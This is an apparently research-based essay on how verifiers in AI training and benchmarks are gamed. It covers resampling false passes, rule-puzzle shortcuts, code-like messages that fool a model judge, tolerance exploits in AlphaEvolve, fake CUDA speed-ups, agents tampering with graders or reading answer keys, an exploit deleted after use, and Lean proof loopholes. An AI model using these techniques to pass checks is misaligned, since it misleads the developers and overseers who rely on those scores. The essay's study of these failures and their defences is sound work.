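Resampling means drawing answers from a model until one passes a verifier. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why a weak model can fail to match a stronger one this way, even with more attempts. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests against much larger test suites.

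Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to whole numbers. It still passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. For some models, a program that had passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o. Such a model cannot match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy by resampling, however large its budget, because more samples do not change the share of its passing programs that are correct.

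The larger test suites may overstate the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an inspection of MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed extended ones. It found that only about half of those programs were wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues also modeled how the risk changes with each attempt. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, they class 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy and 42% as hard. An attempt is correct 87% of the time on an easy task and 13% of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of wrong ones. On a hard task, p is therefore 0.13 and q is 0.87 × 0.25, or about 0.22, so 63% of passes are fake, compared with under 4% on an easy task.

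A rejected attempt is evidence that the task is hard, which makes a fake more likely on the next attempt. Their formulas give these probabilities, assuming that every earlier attempt has failed:

| Attempt | Task is hard | Attempt passes and is correct | Attempt passes and is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

If a fake does as much harm as a correct program does good, the harness should stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. Continuing until every task had a pass would raise the share of tasks solved from 64% to 72%, but also the share with a fake from 17% to 28%. In the team's experiments, when a fake did four times as much harm as a correct program did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested. When fakes did less harm, the best number was sometimes much higher,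 especially for the Code Llama models, and the team could not explain the difference.

Later work extends the analysis to verifiers that return a score, where the developer chooses the threshold for accepting an answer. A higher threshold rejects more wrong answers but also more correct ones. The ROC curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted at each threshold. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes an analysis by Dorner and colleagues of how this curve determines the accuracy that extra computing can achieve. With unlimited attempts, a developer can set a threshold so strict that almost nothing passes. The highest reachable accuracy therefore depends on the end of the curve where almost no wrong answers are accepted, and Gupta and Joshi note that developers cannot predict it from measurements made with little computing.

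Bayes' rule gives the size of the ceiling. If a model is right with probability a, and the verifier is m times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, the accuracy of accepted answers is

am / (am + 1 − a)

The HumanEval tests in the example above accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, so m is 4. On a hard task where a = 0.13, the ceiling is 37%. A verifier that gives scores can do better if a stricter threshold increases m, but a fixed set of pass/fail tests has no threshold to adjust.

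### How capability changes the cost

In Stroebl and colleagues' data, more capable models produced fewer fakes because they made fewer accidental errors. That experiment did not reward models for passing without solving the task. Where selection or training does reward this, greater skill can make fakes easier to produce. On the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Rajan's attack succeeded on 22.4% with Sonnet 4 and 57.8% with Sonnet 5.5. For the 57.8% result, the attacker could see 30 lines of the accepted fix. Without them the rate was 32.0%, which is a better guide to training because a policy would not normally see the fix.

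The tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass honestly were largely the same ones it could fake. Over three runs, it produced at least one passing patch, right or wrong, for 39 tasks, and for 35 of those it produced a wrong patch that passed.

Stronger models can also make mistakes that are harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a verifier that had no reference answer. As the model generating the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. The average number of wrong answers needed to produce one false pass therefore fell from about three to just over one.

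Higher accuracy raises p, but that doesn't necessarily offset this, because developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks and a GRPO group in which every attempt passes provides no training signal. Much of the learning therefore happens on tasks that the model still often fails, where fakes make up a larger share of passes. Factoring doesn't have this problem because a better algorithm reduces the work of solving and faking by the same amount.

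For most other verifiers, a failed attack shows only that the attacker could not fake success with the resources it had. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour per task and told it to try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. The agent failed on all 61 tasks that ran to completion. Rajan then took correct results for 40 tasks and corrupted them, for example by rescaling or shuffling the values, and five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of these graders checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. The agent had completed its attack on four of those five tasks without finding a fake that passed.

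## How verifiers are gamed

A verifier can fail because it examines too little of the answer, such as only the number of rows and the minimum value in a table. It can also examine the right property but measure it badly, for example by stopping a timer before a program has finished. Even when the measurement is sound, the candidate may be able to change the test files, rewrite the results or read the answer key.

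These faults need different repairs. A check that is too narrow needs more test cases, a broken timer needs to be fixed, and the results need to be protected from edits by the program being tested. The faults also leave different evidence, so an inspector who looks only for tampering will miss an answer that passed because the check was too narrow.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars, such as their colour, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must find a short logical rule that is true of every eastbound train and no westbound train. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

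Many differently worded rules are equivalent, so the usual checker applies the answer to the puzzle's trains and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. An answer that just lists the correct labels, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound", passes this check, although it contains no rule and could not label any other train.

Some of these answers listed the eastbound trains by name. Others looked like rules but named individual cars, so that a train counted as eastbound if it contained any car on a list. The team suggests that this second form may reflect pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the task asked for a rule, so a model only trying to follow the required format would write the same thing.

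The team detected both forms by checking each answer a second time on a copy of the puzzle with the trains and cars renamed. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while colours and other properties stay the same. The two puzzles are logically equivalent, so a rule about red cars still works. An answer that mentions train0 fails because the new puzzle has no train of that name. The team counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. This method needs only the model's final answer, not its weights or reasoning, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

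The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table gives results for some of the models on the 250 hardest. The last two columns combine the team's counts to show what the results would have been with the original check alone.

| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Would pass the original check | Share of passes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1% |
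| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% | 96% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 5% | 58% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 nano used a shortcut on 73.6% of these puzzles and found a real rule only 3% of the time. A developer who relied on the original check would still have ranked it well above GPT-5.

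In the earlier calculation of how many passes are fake, the chance of a false pass stayed the same as the task got harder, but here it rose. GPT-5 nano used no shortcuts in the easiest tier, then 37, 147 and 184 in the next three. More computation also led to more shortcuts. Across all the puzzles, GPT-5 mini used none at low effort, 32 at medium and just over 80 at high, though the extra effort also helped it find many more real rules.

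Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts across all models in the easier half of the benchmark and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 nano accounted for nearly three-quarters of them, so the totals mostly reflect that model's behavior.

### What caused the shortcuts

The team concludes that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since the models without it, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, used none. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the team had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and these models differ in many other ways. Two open models trained with RLVR, Olmo-3 7B and Olmo-3 32B, also used no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but longer RLVR training, used 13 shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. This fits the idea that models find the shortcut with further training, but 13 is a small number.

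A controlled training experiment provides better evidence. The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. The only difference was that one copy received rewards from the original check and the other from the check with new names.

For the first copy, the proxy reward and the score on the renamed puzzles rose together until around step 250. The proxy reward then kept rising while the other score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. For the copy trained on renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero throughout. The choice of verifier therefore seems to have caused the hacking, although the team ran each condition only once and used a single kind of puzzle.

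Renaming removes only the shortcuts that depend on names. If every eastbound train has a different combination of colours and lengths, an answer could list each train's full combination instead of its name. This list would still work after renaming because the properties do not change. Both checks test only whether an answer covers the right trains, so neither would reject the list for being too long. Testing the answer on new trains would be more likely to expose the shortcut.

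The original checker was deterministic and external, but its coverage was incomplete. The harness ran normally and computed every label correctly, so inspecting it would not reveal the gaming. The evidence is in the answers, which name particular trains or cars, and in the score, which fell after renaming.

### Older and simpler coverage failures

Similar failures appeared long before language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. In one, an evolutionary system had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. The system produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. A second check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would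 have rejected it.

Benchmarks for AI agents have had equally simple loopholes. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that agents can pass tasks in τ-bench, which tests them in customer-service conversations, by doing nothing or by listing every possible answer. Doing nothing can work when a check looks only at the final state of a database and the correct response to a customer is to leave it unchanged. An agent that never read the request then passes, just like one that correctly refused it. Listing every answer works when the check looks for the right answer but does not penalise wrong ones.

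A proof checker has a similar gap if the formal statement it receives is weaker than the theorem the designer had in mind.

### A judge overwhelmed by code

A verifier may cover every requirement and still return the wrong verdict if its measurement is faulty. This happened during training on Gaia2, a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that compares the changes an agent makes with those a human annotator specified. Reading information doesn't affect the verdict. A program checks for an exact match where a change has one correct value, such as which email to answer. A language model judges whether the wording of a message is equivalent to the annotator's version.

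The team used the verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. In search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the only change the agent has to make is to send the user a message with the answer. The policy learned to fill this message with text that resembled increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted it. One message that was supposed to name the person with whom the user had the most calendar events instead contained a long series of nested conditional commands. It passed even though it contained no usable answer.

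Search tasks were probably vulnerable because the reward depended heavily on one judgement. In a task that also required the agent to move a calendar event, a meaningless message would have failed the exact checks on the event.

The team added another, task-independent check of the message's style. They report that this prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments, but give no figures. They also tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. When it accepted a run, it was right 99% of the time, and it accepted 95% of the successful runs. A simpler verifier that gave a language model all the actions and criteria at once was right about only 53% of the runs it accepted.

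These results support the design, but the labelled runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, not from a policy trained against the verifier. Froger and colleagues also deliberately altered correct runs and checked whether the verdict changed as expected. They acknowledge a similar limit in this test, which can catch only the failures its designers anticipate.

The judge was external because the policy influenced it only through the messages the policy had to write anyway. The benchmark's standard settings make the judge choose its most probable token each time, so randomness was not the main problem. Someone who looked only at the reward would see steady progress, but anyone who read a few of the highest-scoring messages would notice the problem at once, since no user could have understood them.

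### Numerical tolerance in mathematical searches

Ordinary numerical code can also mismeasure an answer, and a search that tries enough candidates is likely to find cases where it does. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, runs an evolutionary search in which a language model modifies programs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and found a better one in several.

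The fitness function was a deterministic program, usually written by the user. In the mode the team used most, the evolving programs were search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good mathematical object, and it received the score of the best object it found. A single program could examine millions of objects in that time. If even one object scored too high because of a flaw in the evaluator, it could determine the program's score.

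Some searches exploited loopholes in their evaluators instead of solving the problem, and the team describes the choice of verifier as critical. For example, suppose the task is to fit a number of equal circles into a square without overlap and make them as large as possible. To allow for rounding errors, the evaluator ignores overlaps smaller than one millionth. A program can then take the best known arrangement and increase every radius by just under half a millionth. The circles now overlap, but the evaluator reports a new record.

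The evaluator may also test a condition at only a few points, like the integral checker described earlier. Suppose that a function must not fall below zero anywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests 1,001 evenly spaced points. The function

f(x) = −sin²(1000πx)

equals zero at every one of those points and is negative everywhere else. If the evaluator allows for rounding error, it will accept a function that breaks the condition almost everywhere. This counts as either a faulty measurement or a lack of coverage, since the two categories overlap.

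*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later project with AlphaEvolve, illustrates a safer design. In its introductory example, the evolving program supplies only the centres of the circles, and the harness calculates the radius. The program cannot report a radius that its arrangement does not allow, so the harness does not need to tolerate small overlaps. The paper leaves it to the mathematician to design a score that reflects the intended mathematics.

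A mathematical object is fairly easy to inspect, even if the program that found it is hard to understand, because an inspector can recalculate its score with exact arithmetic. A new record is suspect if it beats the old one by no more than the evaluator's tolerance.

In one mode, AlphaEvolve looks for a program that works for every size of a problem. Such a program is harder to check than a single object because an evaluator can score it only on some sizes. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues gave the program to another AI system, Deep Think, which proved that the construction was correct, including for the sizes the evaluator could not score. A third system, AlphaProof, then formalised the proof in Lean.

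### False speed-ups on graphics processors

In 2025 Sakana AI withdrew claims about how much its AI system had sped up CUDA kernels, which are small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. A benchmark has to check that a new kernel gives the same result as the original program and then measure how long the kernel takes to run, and either step can go wrong.

The company's researchers later studied these failures in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran an optimisation system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used benchmark. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the fake kernels appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster than the original.

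A few fake speedups can distort an average. If 197 of 200 kernels are 1.5 times as fast as the original and the other three falsely appear to be 100 times as fast, the average speedup is about 3, but the median is still 1.5.

KernelBench had several faults that let kernels pass without doing the required computation. Some tasks had outputs so small that numerical error could be larger than the output. If the correct values are around one millionth and the check allows errors of up to one hundred-thousandth, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass and run very fast. In other tasks the outputs hardly changed when the inputs did, so a kernel could return stored values. Each task also used only one input configuration. The evaluation organisation METR found various problems in about 40 of the benchmark's 250 tasks.

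*Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the Sakana case as a lack of coverage. The kernels were implicitly presented as working on a whole class of inputs, but the benchmark tested them only on inputs the optimiser had already encountered. This explains the stored values but not every false speed-up, because some harnesses also had errors in checking or timing.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write CUDA kernels, describes one such error in KernelBench. The harness ran the original program first, then let the new kernel reuse the memory that held the correct result. A kernel that computed only part of the result would pass because the rest was already there. Determinism failed in this case because the verdict depended on what was left in memory. Running the new kernel first fixed the problem, since the same kernel would then fail.

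Timing errors are harder to find because a kernel can give a correct result and still receive a false score. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares kernels with the limits of the hardware, reports that some agents moved work to a separate queue that the timer did not wait for. Others returned a placeholder that did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after timing had ended. The benchmark now monitors the number of active threads and requires a complete result. It also checks whether a kernel has replaced important functions, which would be tampering rather than a timing error.

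A candidate can also get a correct, fast result that isn't its own work by passing the task to an existing library. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend processors, guards against this by giving credit for speed only if the evaluator can validate the output and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

A program's reported run time must be wrong if it is shorter than the minimum time the hardware needs to move the data. An inspector may catch less extreme fakes by changing the inputs, waiting for all work to finish before stopping the clock, or profiling the code to see what ran.

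Measurement faults can also cause false negatives. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes an agent that used a website correctly but was marked as failing because the site had changed and the evaluator was looking for an element that no longer existed. The evaluation wasn't deterministic either, since the same actions would have passed before the site changed.

### Candidates that can reach the verifier

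Lehman and colleagues' collection also includes an early case of tampering. Researchers were scoring evolved programs by comparing their outputs with correct outputs stored in files. Suddenly, many programs received perfect scores although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran, so the scoring code had nothing to compare and gave perfect marks to that program and others in the population.

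The programs could delete files that the verifier depended on, so the verifier was not external. Many benchmarks for AI agents have had the same weakness. In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley reported an audit of eight of the most influential ones. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit them scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. One of the six perfect scores may be rounded, since the article also describes it as roughly 100%.

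The team attributed the results to a failure to isolate the evaluator from the agent. An agent needs an environment in which it can edit files and run commands, and it is convenient to run the tests there too. But the evaluator then depends on an environment that the agent could have changed.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same team, used an automated auditor called BenchJack on ten benchmarks. BenchJack first mapped the points at which the evaluator handled anything under the agent's control, then looked for known types of flaw, and finally built and ran an exploit. The audit found 219 flaws, and the exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks.

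The team set rules to keep the attacks realistic. An exploit had to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. However, BenchJack's goal was to find an exploit, and it could study the benchmark's code before designing one. As with Rajan's attacks, its scores are therefore not evidence that models cheat when asked to solve the tasks.

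SWE-bench's harness protects its test files, but an agent can still influence the program that runs them. The harness applies the agent's patch inside a container, an isolated copy of the software environment, then restores the test files it will use and runs the tests. It leaves in place any other files the patch added, and some of these can affect how the testing software reports its results. The harness then uses that report without checking it.

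The paper sorts the flaws into eight types. The last column relates them to the distinctions used here.

| Type of flaw | What the benchmark leaves open | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent can change an environment that the evaluator also uses | Externality |
| Execution of agent data | The evaluator runs code or data that the agent supplied | Externality |
| Trust in unreliable output | The evaluator accepts reports that the agent could have influenced | Externality |
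| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights, write access outside its workspace or unrestricted internet access | Often externality |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference solution | Secrecy of the answer |
| Instructions to a model judge | The agent's text can influence how the judge marks it | Measurement |
| Weak text matching | Certain keywords earn credit without a correct answer | Coverage |
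| Gaps in the scoring logic | An easier property earns full credit | Coverage |

Some of these flaws do little damage alone. Internet access, for example, is a serious flaw if the benchmark's answers are on a public website, but may be harmless otherwise. The team found that combinations of flaws often made an attack easier and let it work on more tasks.

Evaluators may also trust the wrong output even when the candidate cannot touch their files. Ray points out that a code verifier can go wrong if it treats a program's printed output as evidence that the program works, because the program controls that output. The verifier needs to call the function itself and compare the returned value with one it obtained independently.

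Tampering with a verifier can affect more than benchmark scores. A policy in training can learn to overwrite an evaluation harness it can access, and a system that rewrites its own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, may be able to alter checks that are part of that code.

### Reading the answer key

An agent that reads a verifier's answer key can submit a correct answer without doing the work. The verifier is still external, but it no longer has information that the agent lacks.

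Wang and colleagues cite a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. In about a quarter of its correct answers, the model had copied the fix from the project's history, which the benchmark had left in the environment. Without those answers, its score is about 61%. Whether such copying counts as reward hacking depends on the purpose of the check. A developer who only wants a software fault repaired may be satisfied with a copied fix, but one who wants to measure or train the ability to repair faults will be misled, because new faults have no existing fix to copy.

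CAISI, the centre within the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, distinguishes solution contamination, in which a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring. In cases of contamination, models have found walkthroughs of cybersecurity exercises online or looked up newer versions of the code they had to repair.

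Models can game a grader by taking advantage of a narrow check or by tampering with the check itself. In some cybersecurity tasks, models crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended weakness, which suggests that the check tested too little. In some coding tasks, models disabled assertions, which are statements that stop a program when something is wrong. This was tampering if the assertions were part of the test.

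### Evidence of tampering

An inspector can often find tampering by comparing the environment before and after a run. Unexpected changes to test files, testing software or stored results are strong evidence. Rerunning the submission in a clean environment can also help, because it removes any changes the agent made outside the submission. A clean rerun would not expose the SWE-bench fault, however, because the file that interferes with the tests can be part of the submitted patch, so the inspector also has to read the patch.

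An agent that reads an answer key may not change any files. Its submission is correct, so further tests won't reveal the cheating. The evidence is in the record of the agent's actions, which might include a command that displayed the project's history or a search for the name of the exercise. CAISI found its examples by using a language model to search its own evaluation logs.

A log of the agent's commands is useful only if the agent cannot edit it. Wang and colleagues mention a documented case in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview deleted its exploit after running it. An inspector who examined only the final state of the environment could have missed the exploit, but a log stored where the model could not edit it would still have contained the commands.

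## Proof checkers and what a checked proof shows

Unlike a test suite, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. If someone writes the proof in a language precise enough for a computer, a short program can check every step. A proof checker is therefore the strongest deterministic external verifier available. But a system can get a proof accepted without proving what the designer intended.

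### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A person or a model writes a formal statement, for instance that n + 0 = n for every natural number n. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it, called a proof term, is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

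People rarely write proof terms by hand. They use tactics, which are commands that build the term or search for one. Tactics can be long programs with bugs, but a faulty tactic normally cannot get a false theorem accepted, because Lean passes the finished term to a much smaller program, the kernel. The kernel checks that each step obeys the rules of the logic and that the whole term has the type given by the statement.

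If the kernel accepts a proof term, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms loaded at the time, assuming the kernel has no bugs and the axioms don't contradict one another. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the steps from a problem's original wording to a reported benchmark score and finds that the kernel checks only one of them. The original problem may be wrong, the translation into Lean may change its meaning, and the harness may record a pass for a proof the kernel didn't accept.

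### Bugs in the surrounding software

A bug in the kernel would be the most serious kind because it could let a false theorem pass every check. The best-documented exploit by a model used a Lean bug outside the kernel. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model from 2025, contained this exploit.

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A file containing it will compile, but Lean normally warns that the theorem is incomplete. The command `apply?` searches the library for a result that would finish the current step. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, `apply?` could insert a hidden `sorry` without recording an error. If an unrelated type error then stopped Lean at the right moment, Lean dropped the theorem without sending it to the kernel or issuing the warning. Lean reported no errors, so a harness that looked only for errors recorded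 a pass.

One of the three proofs was for a problem from the 2005 Putnam competition. An n × n grid contains only 1s and −1s, its rows are mutually orthogonal, and it contains an a × b block of 1s. The task is to prove that ab ≤ n. The model rewrote the inequality in terms of cardinal numbers, which measure the sizes of sets, and then called `apply?` for the only difficult step.

The kernel made no mistake because it never received the theorem. A harness could have caught the fake by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depended on, because Lean would have found no such theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since `apply?` is an ordinary tool for writing Lean and the paper does not report how often the bug earned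 the model a reward in training.

Lean's `native_decide` tactic proves a statement by compiling a calculation to machine code and running it, so anyone who accepts the proof also has to trust Lean's compiler. Bugs in compiled code have produced proofs of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows.

### Added axioms and permissive harnesses

Lean lets a file declare any statement as an axiom, which the kernel then accepts without proof. If a benchmark file or anything it imports declares the target theorem as an axiom, a model can "prove" the theorem by citing it. Benchmark authors often mark an unsolved problem with `sorry`, which creates the same problem because it lets later code cite the unproved statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend a newer keyword, `proof_wanted`, which records the statement without letting later code cite it.

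A harness can close most of these loopholes by listing the axioms each proof depends on and rejecting proofs that use any axiom outside an approved set. The Lean community has released a tool called comparator that does this and also rejects `native_decide`.

Sometimes a project assumes a result on purpose. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a formalisation of a result in geometry, originally assumed theorems from published papers without formally proving them. The team had an agent based on GPT-6 Astra spend several hours looking for counterexamples to these theorems, or for a way to use them to prove a stronger result than the team thought possible. The agent failed to prove the stronger result but found that two of the sources contained wrong claims. The team then began replacing the assumptions with formal proofs, one source at a time.

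The kernel could not have detected those errors. A false assumption leads to a contradiction only if someone derives one, and the team judged that deriving one in Lean would not have been easy.

### Vacuous theorems

Even without bugs or added axioms, a formal statement may be empty. Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem seven (x : ℤ) (h1 : x < 0) (h2 : 0 < x) : x = 7 := by
  omega
```

The theorem states that any integer that is both less than 0 and greater than 0 equals 7. No such integer exists. The tactic `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, combines the two hypotheses to get 0 < 0, which is false, and anything follows from a falsehood. The same proof would work with 8 in place of 7. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is true, and the kernel correctly accepts it, but it gives no information about any integer.

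Vacuous theorems in benchmarks are harder to spot. CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, included one about an infinite word in the letters a and b with smallest period N. To express "smallest", the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so in Lean every word has period 0 and the hypotheses contradicted each other. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof that derives this contradiction in a few lines without solving the intended problem. Requiring the smaller periods to be greater than 0 is enough to repair the statement, and the benchmark now has a corrected version.

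*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check for this fault. The check replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still works, it did not depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The project added the check after contradictory hypotheses turned up in a Lean statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. That statement had passed a review that involved translating it back into ordinary mathematics and comparing the result with the original. The check can still miss a vacuous theorem if the proof does not use the contradiction.

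### Statements with the wrong meaning

A statement can also be much easier than the intended problem even when its hypotheses are satisfiable. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. The Lean version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, omitted the requirement that p be a prime dividing 312, so a solver could choose p = 1, for which the claim is trivial.

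Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the formal statement of an open research problem, number 124 in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

Other mistakes make a true claim impossible to prove. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. One problem asks when t² − 12t + 180 equals 160 for t between 1 and 6, and the answer is t = 2. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and the expression equals 180, which makes the correct answer false in Lean and impossible for any model to prove.

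Definitions can hide the same problems. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) includes an audit of its own theorems and lists 20 entries that prove less than the textbook results they are named after. In 11 of them, the definition already contains the conclusion. This is like defining a "safe bridge" as a bridge together with a proof that it will not collapse, then proving that safe bridges do not collapse. The kernel accepts the theorem, but someone still has to prove that a particular bridge will not collapse.

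### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their software looked for risky patterns and then tried to rule out the risk. For a division a/b, for example, it tried to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and reported a finding if it could not. It produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, and the team counts 398 of them as mechanically proven. The table shows one version of each benchmark.

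| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven | Proven, excluding axiom declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 | 141 |
| miniF2F (v2c) | 488 | 193 | 8 | 8 |
| ProofNet (original) | 371 | 82 | 5 | 5 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 | 9 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 | 1 |

These totals are not error rates. The 13 versions include copies and subsets of the same problems, so the software counted some faults several times. Most findings are also only warnings that arithmetic might go wrong. The team checked 55 such warnings from ProverBench by hand and found that 42 pointed to real faults.

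The team describes the 398 proven findings as carrying a certificate that a statement is unprovable or vacuous, but 199 of them are axiom declarations in ProverBench. A model can cite an axiom, but the declaration doesn't show that any statement is false or vacuous. One of the paper's examples states that −a/(1 + a) is greater than −1 whenever a is greater than −1, which is true. The other 199 proven findings are stronger evidence of faulty statements, though they too include duplicates.

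However, the software cannot check whether a statement matches the original problem, so it would fail to catch many faults like the missing prime. Language models can look for these faults, but they raise many false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning found 87% of the errors in 92 problems whose faults the team already knew about, but only 30% of its warnings were correct.

Some of the faults lower benchmark scores and others raise them. The team tried two provers on 20 problems with proven faults, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. But correcting statements in ProofNet that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. A benchmark with both kinds of fault could produce a plausible overall score even though many of its individual verdicts were misleading.

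### Translating answers before proving them

When a model translates problems into Lean, these errors become part of the verifier. The *JURY-RL* pipeline tries to limit them by having a model judge whether each Lean statement is faithful to the original problem before another model tries to prove it. Of the answers the pipeline accepted, 84.5% were correct. Chen and colleagues report that it accepted 88.0% of correct answers, compared with 96.1% for a model judge that used no proofs.

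Repeated attempts may make this worse. The pipeline can translate and prove the same answer up to 16 times, stopping at the first success. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of turning a wrong answer into a different statement that is provable and passes the faithfulness check. Over 16 independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more attempts on another set of problems. Acceptance rose from 87.6% with 16 attempts to 91.1% with 64. But the reported accuracy and the share of correct answers accepted are identical at both settings, which suggests the test contained only correct answers. If so, it could not show whether extra attempts also increase the acceptance of wrong ones.

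### Lean certificates for new mathematics

Translation also matters when an AI system claims a new theorem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems, including new bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra found the arguments and then formalised each one in Lean.

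Quartz (2026) reported that the published Lean files contain no `sorry` and took this to mean that every step is fully verified. The absence of `sorry` rules out one kind of gap, but the files could still contain added axioms, and the formal statements might not match the problems that mathematicians wanted to solve. Because the same model found the arguments and formalised them, the formal statements are not external in the sense used here, even though the kernel is. Mathematicians can provide an external check of the statements without rereading the proofs, by comparing each final statement and the definitions it uses with the original problem.

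### Formal verification as a fitness function

Proof assistants can also check claims about software. In formal verification, a developer specifies how a program must behave and then proves that the program meets the specification. The computer scientist Adam Chlipala has argued that formal verification could provide an unusually good fitness function for evolutionary search.

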